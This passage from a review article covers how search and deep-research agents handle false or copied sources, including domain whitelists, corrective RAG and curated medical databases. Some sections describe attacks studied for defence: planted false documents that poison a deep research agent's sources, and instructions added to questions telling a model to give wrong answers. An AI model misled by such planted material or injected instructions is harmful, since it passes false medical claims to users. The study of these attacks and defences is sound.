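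The agent then looks for support from researchers who collected their own data, and runs separate searches for evidence against the claim. When several AI assistants agree on an answer, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, similarly uses a prompt to generate two to four search queries aimed at contradicting that answer, for example by finding known exceptions or updated guidelines. Deciding when to stop searching is harder. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) notes that stopping early can leave one-sided evidence, while further searching can bring in noise and conflicting evidence.

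Each note the agent takes should record the source, its date, the kind of study, how certain the researchers were and whether the agent read the full text. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) suggests also recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections the agent added itself. If a journal later retracts a study, the agent can then find every sentence that relied on it.

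Before finishing, the agent rechecks the claims its conclusion depends on. A long report may contain a hundred claims, so the agent can pick out the ones to recheck by asking whether the answer would change if each were false. The answer would change if the 30% figure were false, but not if the year of the drug's approval were wrong. The recheck should come after the last ordinary search, because the false documents in the MisKnow-Agent experiment did the most damage when the agent received them just before writing.

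### Why copies do not count as confirmation

Looking for independent support works only if the agent can tell independent sources from copies. Suppose it gives the dementia claim a 20% chance of being true, and a source is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent source then multiplies the odds by 3:

odds after n independent sources = odds before × 3^n

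A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. Three independent sources that each triple the odds raise them to 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, a probability of 87%. If all three are copies of one source, they count as one, and the odds rise only to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%. An agent that mistakes the copies for independent sources would be 87% confident in a claim that is more likely false than true.

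Many sources fall between these extremes, such as two papers on different years of the same patient registry. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. They are worth three if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are always right or wrong together. Applying the same model to the stronger sources in the dementia example gives a probability of 60% at a correlation of 0.3 and 50% at 0.6.

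Telling a model to count each source only once can therefore make it ignore real evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases where the reports' errors were unrelated, and their probability estimates moved further from the correct ones. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in those cases, but it helped when the reports were true copies.

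Copies are common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or licensed content. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles.

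The researchers then showed models false claims about invented people, with either one news report or three identical reprints from different outlets. The reprints raised the share of claims accepted from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports had different wording, even though rewording a report takes little effort and adds no evidence.

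Adding a note that the reports were all reprints of one story hardly changed the small models' answers. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted most claims based on a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the reprints as one source.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 freely downloadable models conflicting facts from made-up sources. Most favoured a government agency's information over a social media user's, but all 13 favoured the user's when it appeared twice in the prompt. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original preference. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so newer reasoning models may do better.

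Removing the copies before they reach the model seems to work better. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and gave phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied falsehoods it accepted fell from 57–67% to 9%, but the share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

Software that compares wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that language models had rewritten. A test that measured how many of an article's names, dates and figures were new caught most of the rewrites. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. An agent therefore also has to trace where each article's information came from. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes recording this for every claim and accepting confirmation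 only from chains of sources that share no origin.

### Corrective retrieval methods

Developers began automating some of these checks in 2023, mostly for systems that search once and write a short answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Self-RAG, a model trained to judge, as it writes, whether to search, whether a passage is relevant and whether its own statement follows from the passage. Corrective RAG (CRAG) uses a separate small model to score the documents. It trims the good ones, replaces a bad set with results from a new web search, and combines trimmed documents with new results when the scores are unclear. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) explains that Astute RAG also handles conflicts between the documents and what the model learned in training, and chooses its final answer by reliability.

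The scores in CRAG measure relevance more than truth. Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with free components in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The rebuilt system correctly answered 54.4% of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 51.4% for plain RAG, and 85.2% of school science questions, compared with 84.8%. In nine cases Yalavarthi examined closely, the scoring model mainly checked whether names in the question also appeared in the document. A page that named the right drug but made false claims about it would easily pass this check. According to *VERIRAG* (2025), such methods also can't detect selective reporting or p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result).

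The methods do help when sources disagree. On questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence, *EvidentialRAG* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 68.4% for plain RAG, 52.1% for Self-RAG, 45.3% for CRAG and 34.8% for its own method. But an agent may still do better without searching at all. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, collected passages from the web and had a language model put errors into half or all of them. The scores below rate the factual accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's long answers from 0 to 100, averaged over four sets of questions:

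| Method | Half the passages false | All passages false |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Plain RAG | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| Self-RAG | 62.9 | 54.6 |
| Astute RAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

MIRAGE splits the passages into single claims and uses a second model to decide which claims support or contradict one another. It also searches for evidence against the leading claims. If too many claims conflict, or too few websites support them, it discards the search results and answers from memory. When half the passages were false, removing the search for opposing evidence lowered its score from 83.4 to 71.0.

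The test suited this approach in two ways. GPT-4o-mini could answer most of the questions from memory, which would not work for last month's trial. The errors also went into each passage separately, so false passages tended to contradict each other. MIRAGE gives each claim c a score:

score(c) = log(1 + n(c)) + α × trust in the website + β × relevance

Here n(c) is the number of supporting claims in other passages, and α and β are fixed weights. If three websites reprinted the same false article, the copies would support each other and raise n(c) for the article's claims. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation repeated across sources may look trustworthy.

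### Two defences for deep research systems

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow against their false documents. One was a prompt added to the user's question. It told the system to treat retrieved information as unverified, to qualify or omit anything with weak support, and to base its conclusion only on primary sources or on independent sources that did not appear to repeat the same unsupported claim.

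The other defence was a checking agent that ran after DeerFlow had written its report, using the same language model. It picked out the important claims and searched for evidence on each. It then kept the claims it found support for, corrected those that the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest. The table gives the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion:

| Defence | Lowest of the three models | Highest (Intern-S1-Pro) |
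|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% |
| Verification prompt | 37% | 57% |
| Checking agent | 20% | 58% |
| Both | 15% | 62% |

Each defence helped every model, and combining them worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. But for Intern-S1-Pro, the combination did worse than either defence alone. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the checker searching the same contaminated source pool as DeerFlow. If the prompt had led DeerFlow to treat the false claim as doubtful, the checker could find the false documents again, treat them as evidence and restore the claim. The pool contained up to three documents with the same false conclusion, attributed to different institutions, so they could easily be mistaken for independent confirmation.

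This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by giving the checker a clean source pool. The difference of four or five points across 100 tasks could also be due to chance. Because the same model does the checking, it may repeat its own mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents that share a model family or document collection provide much less independent information than their number suggests. A checker would probably do better with a different source pool, such as a trial registry for the dementia claim or the software company's own website for Gaussian 23.

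A general warning seems to do less than specific instructions. Dong and colleagues found that adding a reminder about unreliable websites to the prompt had little effect on agents that searched only once. These agents could not look for more evidence, whereas DeerFlow could act on its instructions over several searches. A separate model that filtered the search results roughly halved the failures, although it caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages. Most of the pages it caught were fairly obvious, so a well-written false paper would be more likely to get through.

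The rates for DeerFlow count only false conclusions, not the true claims that the defences weakened or removed. A cautious checker could reject a genuine new trial only because nobody has repeated it yet, and these rates would not include that error.

### Whether citations support the claims

A more basic check is whether the cited page supports the sentence that cites it. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and deep research configurations in August 2025, using 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts. It split each answer into statements and used a language model to compare every statement with the text of every listed source.

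| Deep research system | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations whose page supported the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The paper's text gives a lower figure of 40.3% for Gemini's citations. The columns can differ widely because a system may cite a few pages accurately but leave most of its statements unsupported. Perplexity averaged 0.2 citations per statement. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer and GPT-5 listed 18, but listing more sources did not ensure better support.

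The exact percentages are uncertain. The model's judgements of support correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators, and the researchers' software couldn't read the pages at about 15% of the web addresses. All these products have also changed since then. But the gap between GPT-5 and the others is too large to be only measurement error, and it shows that good citation was already possible in 2025.

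The audit also found that deep research systems failed to include points from both sides in 54.7% to 94.8% of their answers to debate questions worded to favour one side. GPT-5, which had the best citations, had the lowest rate.

A cited page can support a claim that is false. For example, a report might call bixonimania an eye condition linked to blue light and cite the invented preprint, which says the same. A report can also give the drug's correct approval date but link to the wrong page. An agent can check a citation using only the sentence and the cited page, but it needs evidence from somewhere else to check whether the claim is true.

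## Limiting web search to trusted sites

A checker can miss an agent's errors when its own search returns the same false pages the agent used. A list of trusted sites keeps most of those pages out of the search results, but someone has to decide in advance which sites can answer the question.

### How a domain filter works

A developer sends the search tool a list of permitted web domains with the user's request, and the tool returns only pages on those domains. According to OpenAI's *Web search* guide, a list can contain up to 100 permitted domains or 100 blocked ones, and each entry covers its subdomains. The guide's example, a question about a diabetes drug, permits PubMed, the US registry of clinical trials, the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the US drug regulator, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

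A filter is an extreme case of weighting sources by reliability. In the formula score = sim × λ(s), the weight λ is 1 for permitted sites and 0 for all others. The permitted pages keep their order, so an irrelevant or outdated page on a permitted site can still come first. The model reads and summarises the permitted pages as it would without the filter.

The filter doesn't change what the model learned in training. Anthropic's *Web search tool* guide explains that Claude models decide when to search, and that they answer questions about established facts directly. A model that had learned about bixonimania in training could therefore repeat the claim without searching.

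With Anthropic's tool, a developer sets the list of trusted sites for each request, and an administrator can restrict the domains for a whole organisation. In some products, the user can enter a list. None of these people needs to be an expert on the question, and a user may not know that a list exists.

Anthropic's *Server tools* guide says developers can permit searches of just one part of a site, such as its guidelines section. The separate tool for opening pages accepts only whole domains, so an agent that has to open the guidelines needs permission for the entire site. Site filters may also fail sometimes. In a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a user reported that blocked sites still turned up in 13 of 213 cases. This is one person's report and the cause is unclear, but developers can check for themselves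 because OpenAI's tool can list every address the model consulted.

### The neurology study

The most detailed test of limiting search to chosen sites comes from medicine. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, used 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. Three Perplexity models answered every question four times with the open web and four times with search limited to the Academy's website (aan.com) and the site of its journals (neurology.org).

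The researchers put the same questions to OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that searches its own index of biomedical literature. Two neurologists rated all 3,640 answers without knowing which system produced them, and a third settled disagreements. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an inaccurate one and 0 for a wrong one. An inaccurate answer was incomplete or had a minor error that could cause misunderstanding, while a wrong one failed to answer the question or could mislead or harm a patient.

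| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites | Rise in average rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.34) |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |

OpenEvidence scored 82.5%. The filter helped the weakest model most, bringing it almost level with the stronger models searching the open web. Answers also became more consistent. The four answers to a question received differing ratings for almost a third of the questions with Sonar on the open web, compared with 13% with Sonar-Pro and the filter.

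The filter did much less to prevent plainly wrong answers. Because the three shares add up to 1, the average rating depends only on the shares of correct and wrong answers:

average rating = 2 × correct + 1 × inaccurate + 0 × wrong = 1 + correct − wrong

For Sonar-Pro and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the average rating and the share of correct answers both rose by about 0.08, so the share of wrong answers hardly changed. On balance, the filter turned inaccurate answers into correct ones. Only basic Sonar gave clearly fewer wrong answers with the filter. On the open web, 11.7% of its answers were wrong, and Masanneck and colleagues put the reduction at about a third.

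The remaining errors may come more from applying the guidelines than from finding them. All three models did better on factual questions than on patient cases, with or without the filter. In an earlier study by the same team, a GPT-4o system that could search only the relevant guidelines still got more than one answer in ten at least partly wrong. It scored one or two points below the two stronger Perplexity models with the filter.

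### Why sources mattered less for the stronger models

The researchers also labelled every cited source as professional or non-professional, counting news sites, blogs and general health portals as non-professional. They then calculated odds ratios, which compare the odds of a better rating with and without a given kind of source. For Sonar, the odds ratio was 0.50 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.66) when an answer cited at least one non-professional source. Halving the odds would reduce a 60% chance of being correct (odds of 1.5) to 43% (odds of 0.75). Citing the Academy or its journals was associated with better ratings, with an odds ratio of 2.18 (1.64 to 2.89).

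Sonar-Pro showed a significant association only for citing the Academy or its journals (odds ratio 6.85). Sonar-Reasoning-Pro showed no significant association with either kind of source.

One likely reason is that the stronger models had more evidence to compare. Sonar and Sonar-Pro both ran on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, but Sonar-Pro could take in more text and so more sources. A single blog should have less influence among many pages, just as extra searches reduced the influence of the unreliable page in the SAFESEARCH experiment. On the open web, Sonar-Pro got about 80% of answers right, slightly more than Sonar did with the filter. Sonar-Pro had other improvements, but the comparison suggests that reading more widely can help about as much as restricting the sources. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, which ran on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, may also have been better at ignoring weak pages.

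The odds ratios don't show that bad sources caused the bad answers. A model may cite a blog because its search found no guideline, and questions where this happens are probably harder. The comparison between open and filtered search avoids this problem because each model answered the same questions with both kinds of search.

### Whether the test favoured the filter

The questions came from guidelines that the Academy publishes on the two permitted sites, so the filter limited the models' searches to the sites that contained the answers. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which site has the answer, so a list of trusted sites would probably help less.

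Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this problem but give reasons to think it doesn't explain the whole gain. They had partly reworded the questions, half of the questions required applying recommendations to a patient, and no model came close to a perfect score. They also argue that the benefit came from authoritative sources in general, not these two sites in particular, because OpenEvidence performed similarly with a much broader literature.

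The comparison with OpenEvidence supports the argument less than it first appears to. OpenEvidence scored only one to three points above the two stronger Perplexity models on the open web, and five to seven points below them with the filter. If any authoritative literature were enough, its score would probably be closer to the filtered ones. But the comparison is weak evidence either way, because OpenEvidence's maker does not disclose its technical details, it returned the same answers on every repeat, and its difference from the filtered models was not statistically significant. Masanneck and colleagues suggest asking the same questions with search limited to European neurology guidelines, which would be a better test.

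A test with broader questions found no clear benefit. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a medical agent they built at the company TietAI and scored on 525 cases drawn from real conversations with clinicians. Plain keyword searches had been returning forum spam and dictionary pages, so the researchers first blocked 30 domains and discarded results with low relevance scores. The agent's overall score then rose by 1.3 points with one AI grader and fell by 0.7 with another, both within the margin of error.

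In a later version, they instructed the agent to search only sites such as PubMed, the World Health Organization and leading medical journals. They estimate that this raised scores on consultations and difficult cases by 5 to 6 points, but they class that gain as noise too, and they did not score this change separately from others. The agent could still search other sites, so the result is little evidence of how an enforced list would perform. It does suggest that we shouldn't expect the gain of 8 to 18 points seen in neurology everywhere.

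### Wikipedia compared with the open web

Limiting search to fewer sources might also reduce prejudiced or harmful answers. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models with no search, with search limited to Wikipedia and with open web search. The models were GPT-4o-mini and four small, freely downloadable ones with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Some prompts were questions that could draw a stereotyped answer, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. Others were requests for help with harassment, fraud or other harmful acts.

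Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for less biased or less harmful answers. The table averages the five models' scores, and both kinds of search used the same agent software.

| Test | No search | Wikipedia | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype questions | 4.38 | 3.13 | 3.17 |
| Discriminatory requests | 3.85 | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| Unsafe questions | 4.91 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
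| Harmful web tasks | 4.54 | 3.96 | 3.81 |

Search lowered the scores on every test, but limiting it to Wikipedia didn't help consistently. Scores were slightly worse with Wikipedia than with the open web on three tests and slightly better on one. The models refused 87% of requests without search, 66% with Wikipedia and 63% with the open web, and one model, Qwen2.5-3B, accounted for most of the difference between Wikipedia and the open web. The abstract of the conference version, *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, describes a consistent decline as access broadens. The scores clearly support a decline from no search to search, but not a further one from Wikipedia to the open web.

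Yu and colleagues then varied how much one model, Llama 3.2, retrieved from Wikipedia. A single document caused most of the decline, and four rounds of searching with ten documents each added little. Better queries raised the share of relevant documents that the agent found from 17% to 50% but didn't restore the original scores. Limiting search to trusted sites would leave in place the instructions to search and summarise, which the researchers suggest shift the model towards completing the task and away from considering whether to refuse it.

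These results concern requests that a model should refuse or handle with care, so they are limited evidence about false findings in research. On 250 harmless questions, web search did not significantly change the harmfulness scores. Search also made factual answers more accurate, but the questions matched the sources, as in the neurology study. The researchers tested Wikipedia search on questions about Wikipedia articles and web search on questions about web pages.

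### Limiting search by date

A date limit restricts results by time instead of by site. A user might want only recent pages, to avoid outdated advice, or only pages from before a certain date, to see what researchers knew then. In the dementia example, a date range that ended before a journal retracted a study would exclude the retraction, and one that started too late would exclude the original trial.

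In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected papers on scientific breakthroughs from 2000 to 2024 and removed half or three-quarters of the words from the abstracts. Agents filled in the missing words using Google searches with a cutoff date three years before publication, in the year of publication or three years after it. The researchers scored each completed abstract by how closely its meaning matched the original.

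The cut-off date affected the scores of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, all now old models, but it affected the more capable ones less. They may have needed the search less because they had seen these well-known papers in training. When a search returned little of use, the agents filled the gaps from memory, so a strict limit won't necessarily make an agent report that it found nothing.

In a second test, the agents chose between search tools that each covered a single year. By default they chose the latest year. The researchers then told them to reason step by step about which period was relevant. When half the words were missing from papers published in 2015, this instruction raised GPT-4-turbo's similarity score from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.79 to 0.61. Letting an agent choose its own filter therefore helped only when the model could choose well.

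### When a site list fails

A list can't help with a question that its sites don't cover. Suppose the filter raises accuracy by a gain g on questions the sites cover and lowers it by a loss l on all others. It improves accuracy overall only if the share of covered questions q is large enough:

q × g > (1 − q) × l, or q > l / (l + g)

In the neurology study, Sonar-Pro gained about 8 points from the filter. The study has no estimate of the loss on questions the permitted sites don't cover, because they covered every question tested. If that loss were 20 points, the filter would be worthwhile only if the sites covered more than 71% of a user's questions. For basic Sonar, which gained 18 points, the threshold would be 53%, so a strong model needs a list that matches the user's questions more closely than a weak one does.

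The dementia question shows how easily a list can be too narrow. Trials of blood-pressure drugs often appear in heart journals, which a list of neurology sites would leave out. The agent might then answer from memory or from the few neurology papers on the subject, and the user would see only respectable citations. Masanneck and colleagues propose a separate component that would choose the list based on each question's medical field and type. They haven't tested it, and a wrong choice would hide relevant evidence from the model that writes the answer.

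Trusted sites can also be wrong. On 19 November 2025, the CDC changed a page on vaccine safety to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* (2025) reported that this went against a longstanding medical consensus. Researchers questioned the website's credibility in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. An agent whose list of allowed sites included the CDC's domain, as OpenAI's example does, could find a false claim there the next day even if nobody had changed the list.

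A list with several authorities would return both sides of this dispute. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that mainstream professional health organisations condemned the CDC's changes, and that the public can no longer assume the agency and those organisations agree. The filter gives each permitted site the same weight, so the model has to choose between them. It may well favour the CDC, since most models in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues preferred a government agency's information to a social media user's. However, that experiment did not compare an agency with a medical association.

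Doctors have changed which sources they trust. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, August 2026) reported that many pediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and that some were writing their own. Official chatbots need the same scrutiny. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions and found errors in some of its answers.

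Removing the CDC from a list of permitted sites would also remove its disease statistics and many accurate pages. Blocking only the vaccine page would be more precise, but Anthropic's tool doesn't accept permitted and blocked sites in the same request. The developer would instead have to permit the acceptable parts of the site one by one and recheck them whenever the agency revised them.

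## How curated databases are built and what they gain

Curators select individual documents instead of whole sites, so a database can include the CDC's disease statistics and leave out the agency's page on vaccines and autism. Developers of medical databases follow similar steps, most of which each reduce a specific risk of the open web.

### From documents to answers

| Step | Risk of the open web that it reduces |
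|---|---|
| Choose documents by stated criteria | False, commercial and planted pages |
| Record each document's version and date | Old advice that looks current |
| Remove duplicates | Copies that look like independent confirmation |
| Split documents into passages, each with its title or page number | Notes that lose their source |
| Turn the passages into vectors and index them | None (this step makes the collection searchable) |
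| Retrieve the closest passages and rerank them | Answers based on a search snippet, and near-matches that crowd out the right page |
| Answer with citations to the passages | References to papers that don't exist |
| Decline when no passage is close enough | Weak pages that fill a gap in the evidence |

The first step, choosing the sources, matters most, and the criteria vary widely. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026) used a single website that nurses use to educate patients. The chatbot in *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kelly, Noctor and colleagues, 2025) searched three documents: a patient booklet and two guides for health professionals. By contrast, *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) collected 45 million open-access papers.

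An expert can read three documents and vouch for them, but nobody can read 45 million papers, so developers have to select them by a rule. A rule like "open access" keeps out supplement advertisements but not bad studies. A database for the dementia question might accept guidelines from named medical bodies and randomised trials with a registry entry, and exclude retracted papers. If the developers publish these criteria, other people can see what the database leaves out.

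Cleaning comes next. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (Jamil, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) started with 24,612 articles from 14 Turkish hospitals and healthcare providers and kept 22,135 after removing duplicates and low-quality text. This kind of cleaning catches repeated, incomplete or garbled articles, but not false medical claims.

Each Turkish article came with its publication date, the date of its last update and its web address. The diabetes study shows why dates matter. Its reviewers accepted the chatbot's answer about how often patients should see a doctor only as appropriate for the time when the source document was written. Version records also matter for research, because results apply to the version tested. Asai and colleagues tested a version of the OpenScholar collection that ended in January 2023, while the newest runs to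 October 2024.

Passages have to be short enough to match a specific question and long enough to keep their context. OpenScholar uses blocks of 250 words and adds the paper's title to each. Kelly and colleagues chose much larger blocks so that each would probably include a page header with the document's name and page number, which the chatbot needed for its citations. If a passage is too short, the sentence reporting that the blood-pressure drug cut dementia by 30% may be separated from the sentence limiting the result to patients under 75. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, answers contained 75% of the words in the reference answer when the model received whole web pages and 63% when it received extracts.

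A neural network called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector. The index links vectors that lie near one another, so a search can follow the links instead of comparing the question with every passage. This saves a lot of time in OpenScholar's collection of 234 million passages, although it can occasionally miss the closest match.

The choice of embedding model strongly affects whether a search finds the right page. Zhang and colleagues tested this with questions that the heart-failure site could answer. The right page was among the first seven results 94% of the time with MedCPT, a biomedical model trained for search, 69% with a keyword search, and 37% with BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text but not for search. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) used an English embedding model with Swedish exam questions, which may have made its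 search less precise.

Comparing vectors is fast but crude, because the embedding model processes the question and the passage separately. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that processes the two together and scores how well they match. OpenScholar collects at least 100 candidate passages for its reranker and keeps no more than three from any one paper, so a single study can't dominate the evidence. It also gives some weight to a study's citation count, which again favors popular papers over new findings.

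The model receives the best passages with the question and writes its answer. In the diabetes study, the model was instructed to name the document, section and page it had used. A researcher checked the 32 answers that cited a document, and 30 gave the right page or section. In the other two, the information was elsewhere in the documents. A later version of Almanac, a Stanford system for medical questions, gave correct citations for 91% of questions (Zakka, Shad and colleagues, 2024, *Almanac*). The citations failed when the model relied on its own knowledge instead of a retrieved passage.

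Developers handle questions that their collection doesn't cover in different ways. Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort questions before the search. It flagged all 26 questions that the system should not answer, such as requests for specific medication, but it also wrongly flagged 12 of the 83 that the system should have answered. The diabetes chatbot could answer from the model's general knowledge if it warned the user that the information might not be clinically valid. Other systems decline to answer when no passage is similar enough to the question, so their developers must choose a similarity measure and a cut-off.

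### Cosine similarity and the cut-off

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For a question q and a passage d, it is:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

To calculate q · d, the program multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in d and adds the products. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q. The similarity score ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the two texts are closer in meaning.

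Real vectors contain many numbers (1,536 in Almanac's case), and the individual numbers have no simple meaning. Suppose instead that a vector has only two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns the blood-pressure drug and the second for how much it concerns dementia. The question "Does the drug lower the risk of dementia?" has the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5.

| Passage | Vector | Length | q · d | Cosine similarity |
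|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of the drug against dementia | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Guideline on dementia care | (0, 2) | 2 | 8 | 8 / 10 = 0.80 |
| Dosing instructions for the drug | (10, 0) | 10 | 30 | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |

The first version of Almanac (Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2023) had a cut-off of 0.83. With that cut-off, the model in this example would receive only the trial. If the collection did not contain the trial, the model would receive nothing and should reply that it has too little information. Ranking by q · d alone, without dividing by the lengths, would put the dosing instructions first.

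An invented trial of the same drug could also have the vector (4, 3) and score 0.96, so the system depends on whoever chose the documents to exclude it.

A cut-off also suits only the embedding model it was chosen for. Kelly and colleagues note that with SBERT, another embedding model, sentences with nearly identical meanings typically score about 0.85 or higher. A cut-off of 0.83 with SBERT would therefore exclude almost every passage that did more than reword the question. Developers can set a sensible value by testing questions whose answers they know are in the collection and questions whose answers are not.

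Extra text in a question can lower its similarity to the stored articles below the cut-off. Zakka and colleagues added instructions designed to derail the model, such as orders to give wrong answers, to 25 medical questions. Almanac passed 95% of these tests and ChatGPT passed none. Almanac passed because the added text lowered the similarity, so the system declined to answer. In the example, suppose a third number measures unrelated material. The question with the added text becomes (3, 4, 5) and the trial (4, 3, 0), and their similarity falls from 0.96 to 0.68. This protects the system from the bad instruction, but a patient who included the same question in a long message might also get no answer.

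### What a test of curation has to compare

To find out whether a curated collection is safer than the web, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with each source. Many medical studies instead compare a model that searches a collection with a model that has no retrieval at all. Their result combines two effects:

corpus − no retrieval = (open web − no retrieval) + (corpus − open web)

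The benefit of curation is the difference between a model's accuracy with a curated corpus and its accuracy with open-web search. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly from memory, 75% with open-web search and 75% with a curated corpus. A study that compared the corpus only with memory would report a 15-point gain, even though curation added nothing.

Retrieval can help even when nobody has vetted the collection. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* (Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on cancer questions with and without access to about 59,000 online conversations between patients and doctors. With retrieval, its answers scored 12.6% higher on word overlap with the doctors' real replies. Those replies came from the same dataset as the retrieved conversations, so some of the improvement may be in style,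 but three medical experts also rated the answers with retrieval as more accurate.

Makino, She and colleagues (2025) studied atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance*. Their curated source was a database of questions and answers that they wrote based on one review article. The table shows what each study compared its curated collection with.

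| Study | Collection | Comparison | Tests the collection against the open web? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zakka and colleagues, 2023 | Selected medical sources | ChatGPT without retrieval | No |
| Moëll and colleagues | Medical texts | Same model without retrieval | No |
| Makino and colleagues | Answers based on one review | GPT-4o, apparently without search | Probably not |
| Zhang and colleagues | One heart-failure website | Other ways of searching the same site | No |
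| Kelly and colleagues | Three diabetes documents | None | No |
| Zakka and colleagues, 2024 | Selected medical sources | ChatGPT-4, Bing and Bard | Partly |
| Asai and colleagues | 45 million papers | GPT-4o, PaperQA2 and Perplexity Pro | Partly |

"Partly" means that at least one rival searched the web but also differed in other ways, such as its language model. None of the seven studies changed only the source pool. The neurology study did, but it used a list of two websites instead of a curated corpus.

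### Gains over a model without retrieval

Almanac was an early attempt to connect a language model to selected medical sources. It could fetch pages from a list of approved websites, store them in a vector database and use a calculator. In a 2023 test, physicians rated its answers and ChatGPT's on 130 questions, 25 from each of five specialties and five that required a calculation. Almanac scored 18 percentage points higher for factuality on average, with the largest difference in cardiology (91% versus 69%).

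The factuality rating covered both whether an answer was right and whether it gave a valid source. The second criterion favours a system that retrieves documents, and ChatGPT gave correct sources only 56% of the time. Almanac got all five calculations right and ChatGPT got none, but that difference came from Almanac's calculator. The two systems' answers were about equally complete, and the physicians preferred ChatGPT's 57% of the time. Zakka and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's training had made its answers sound more human.

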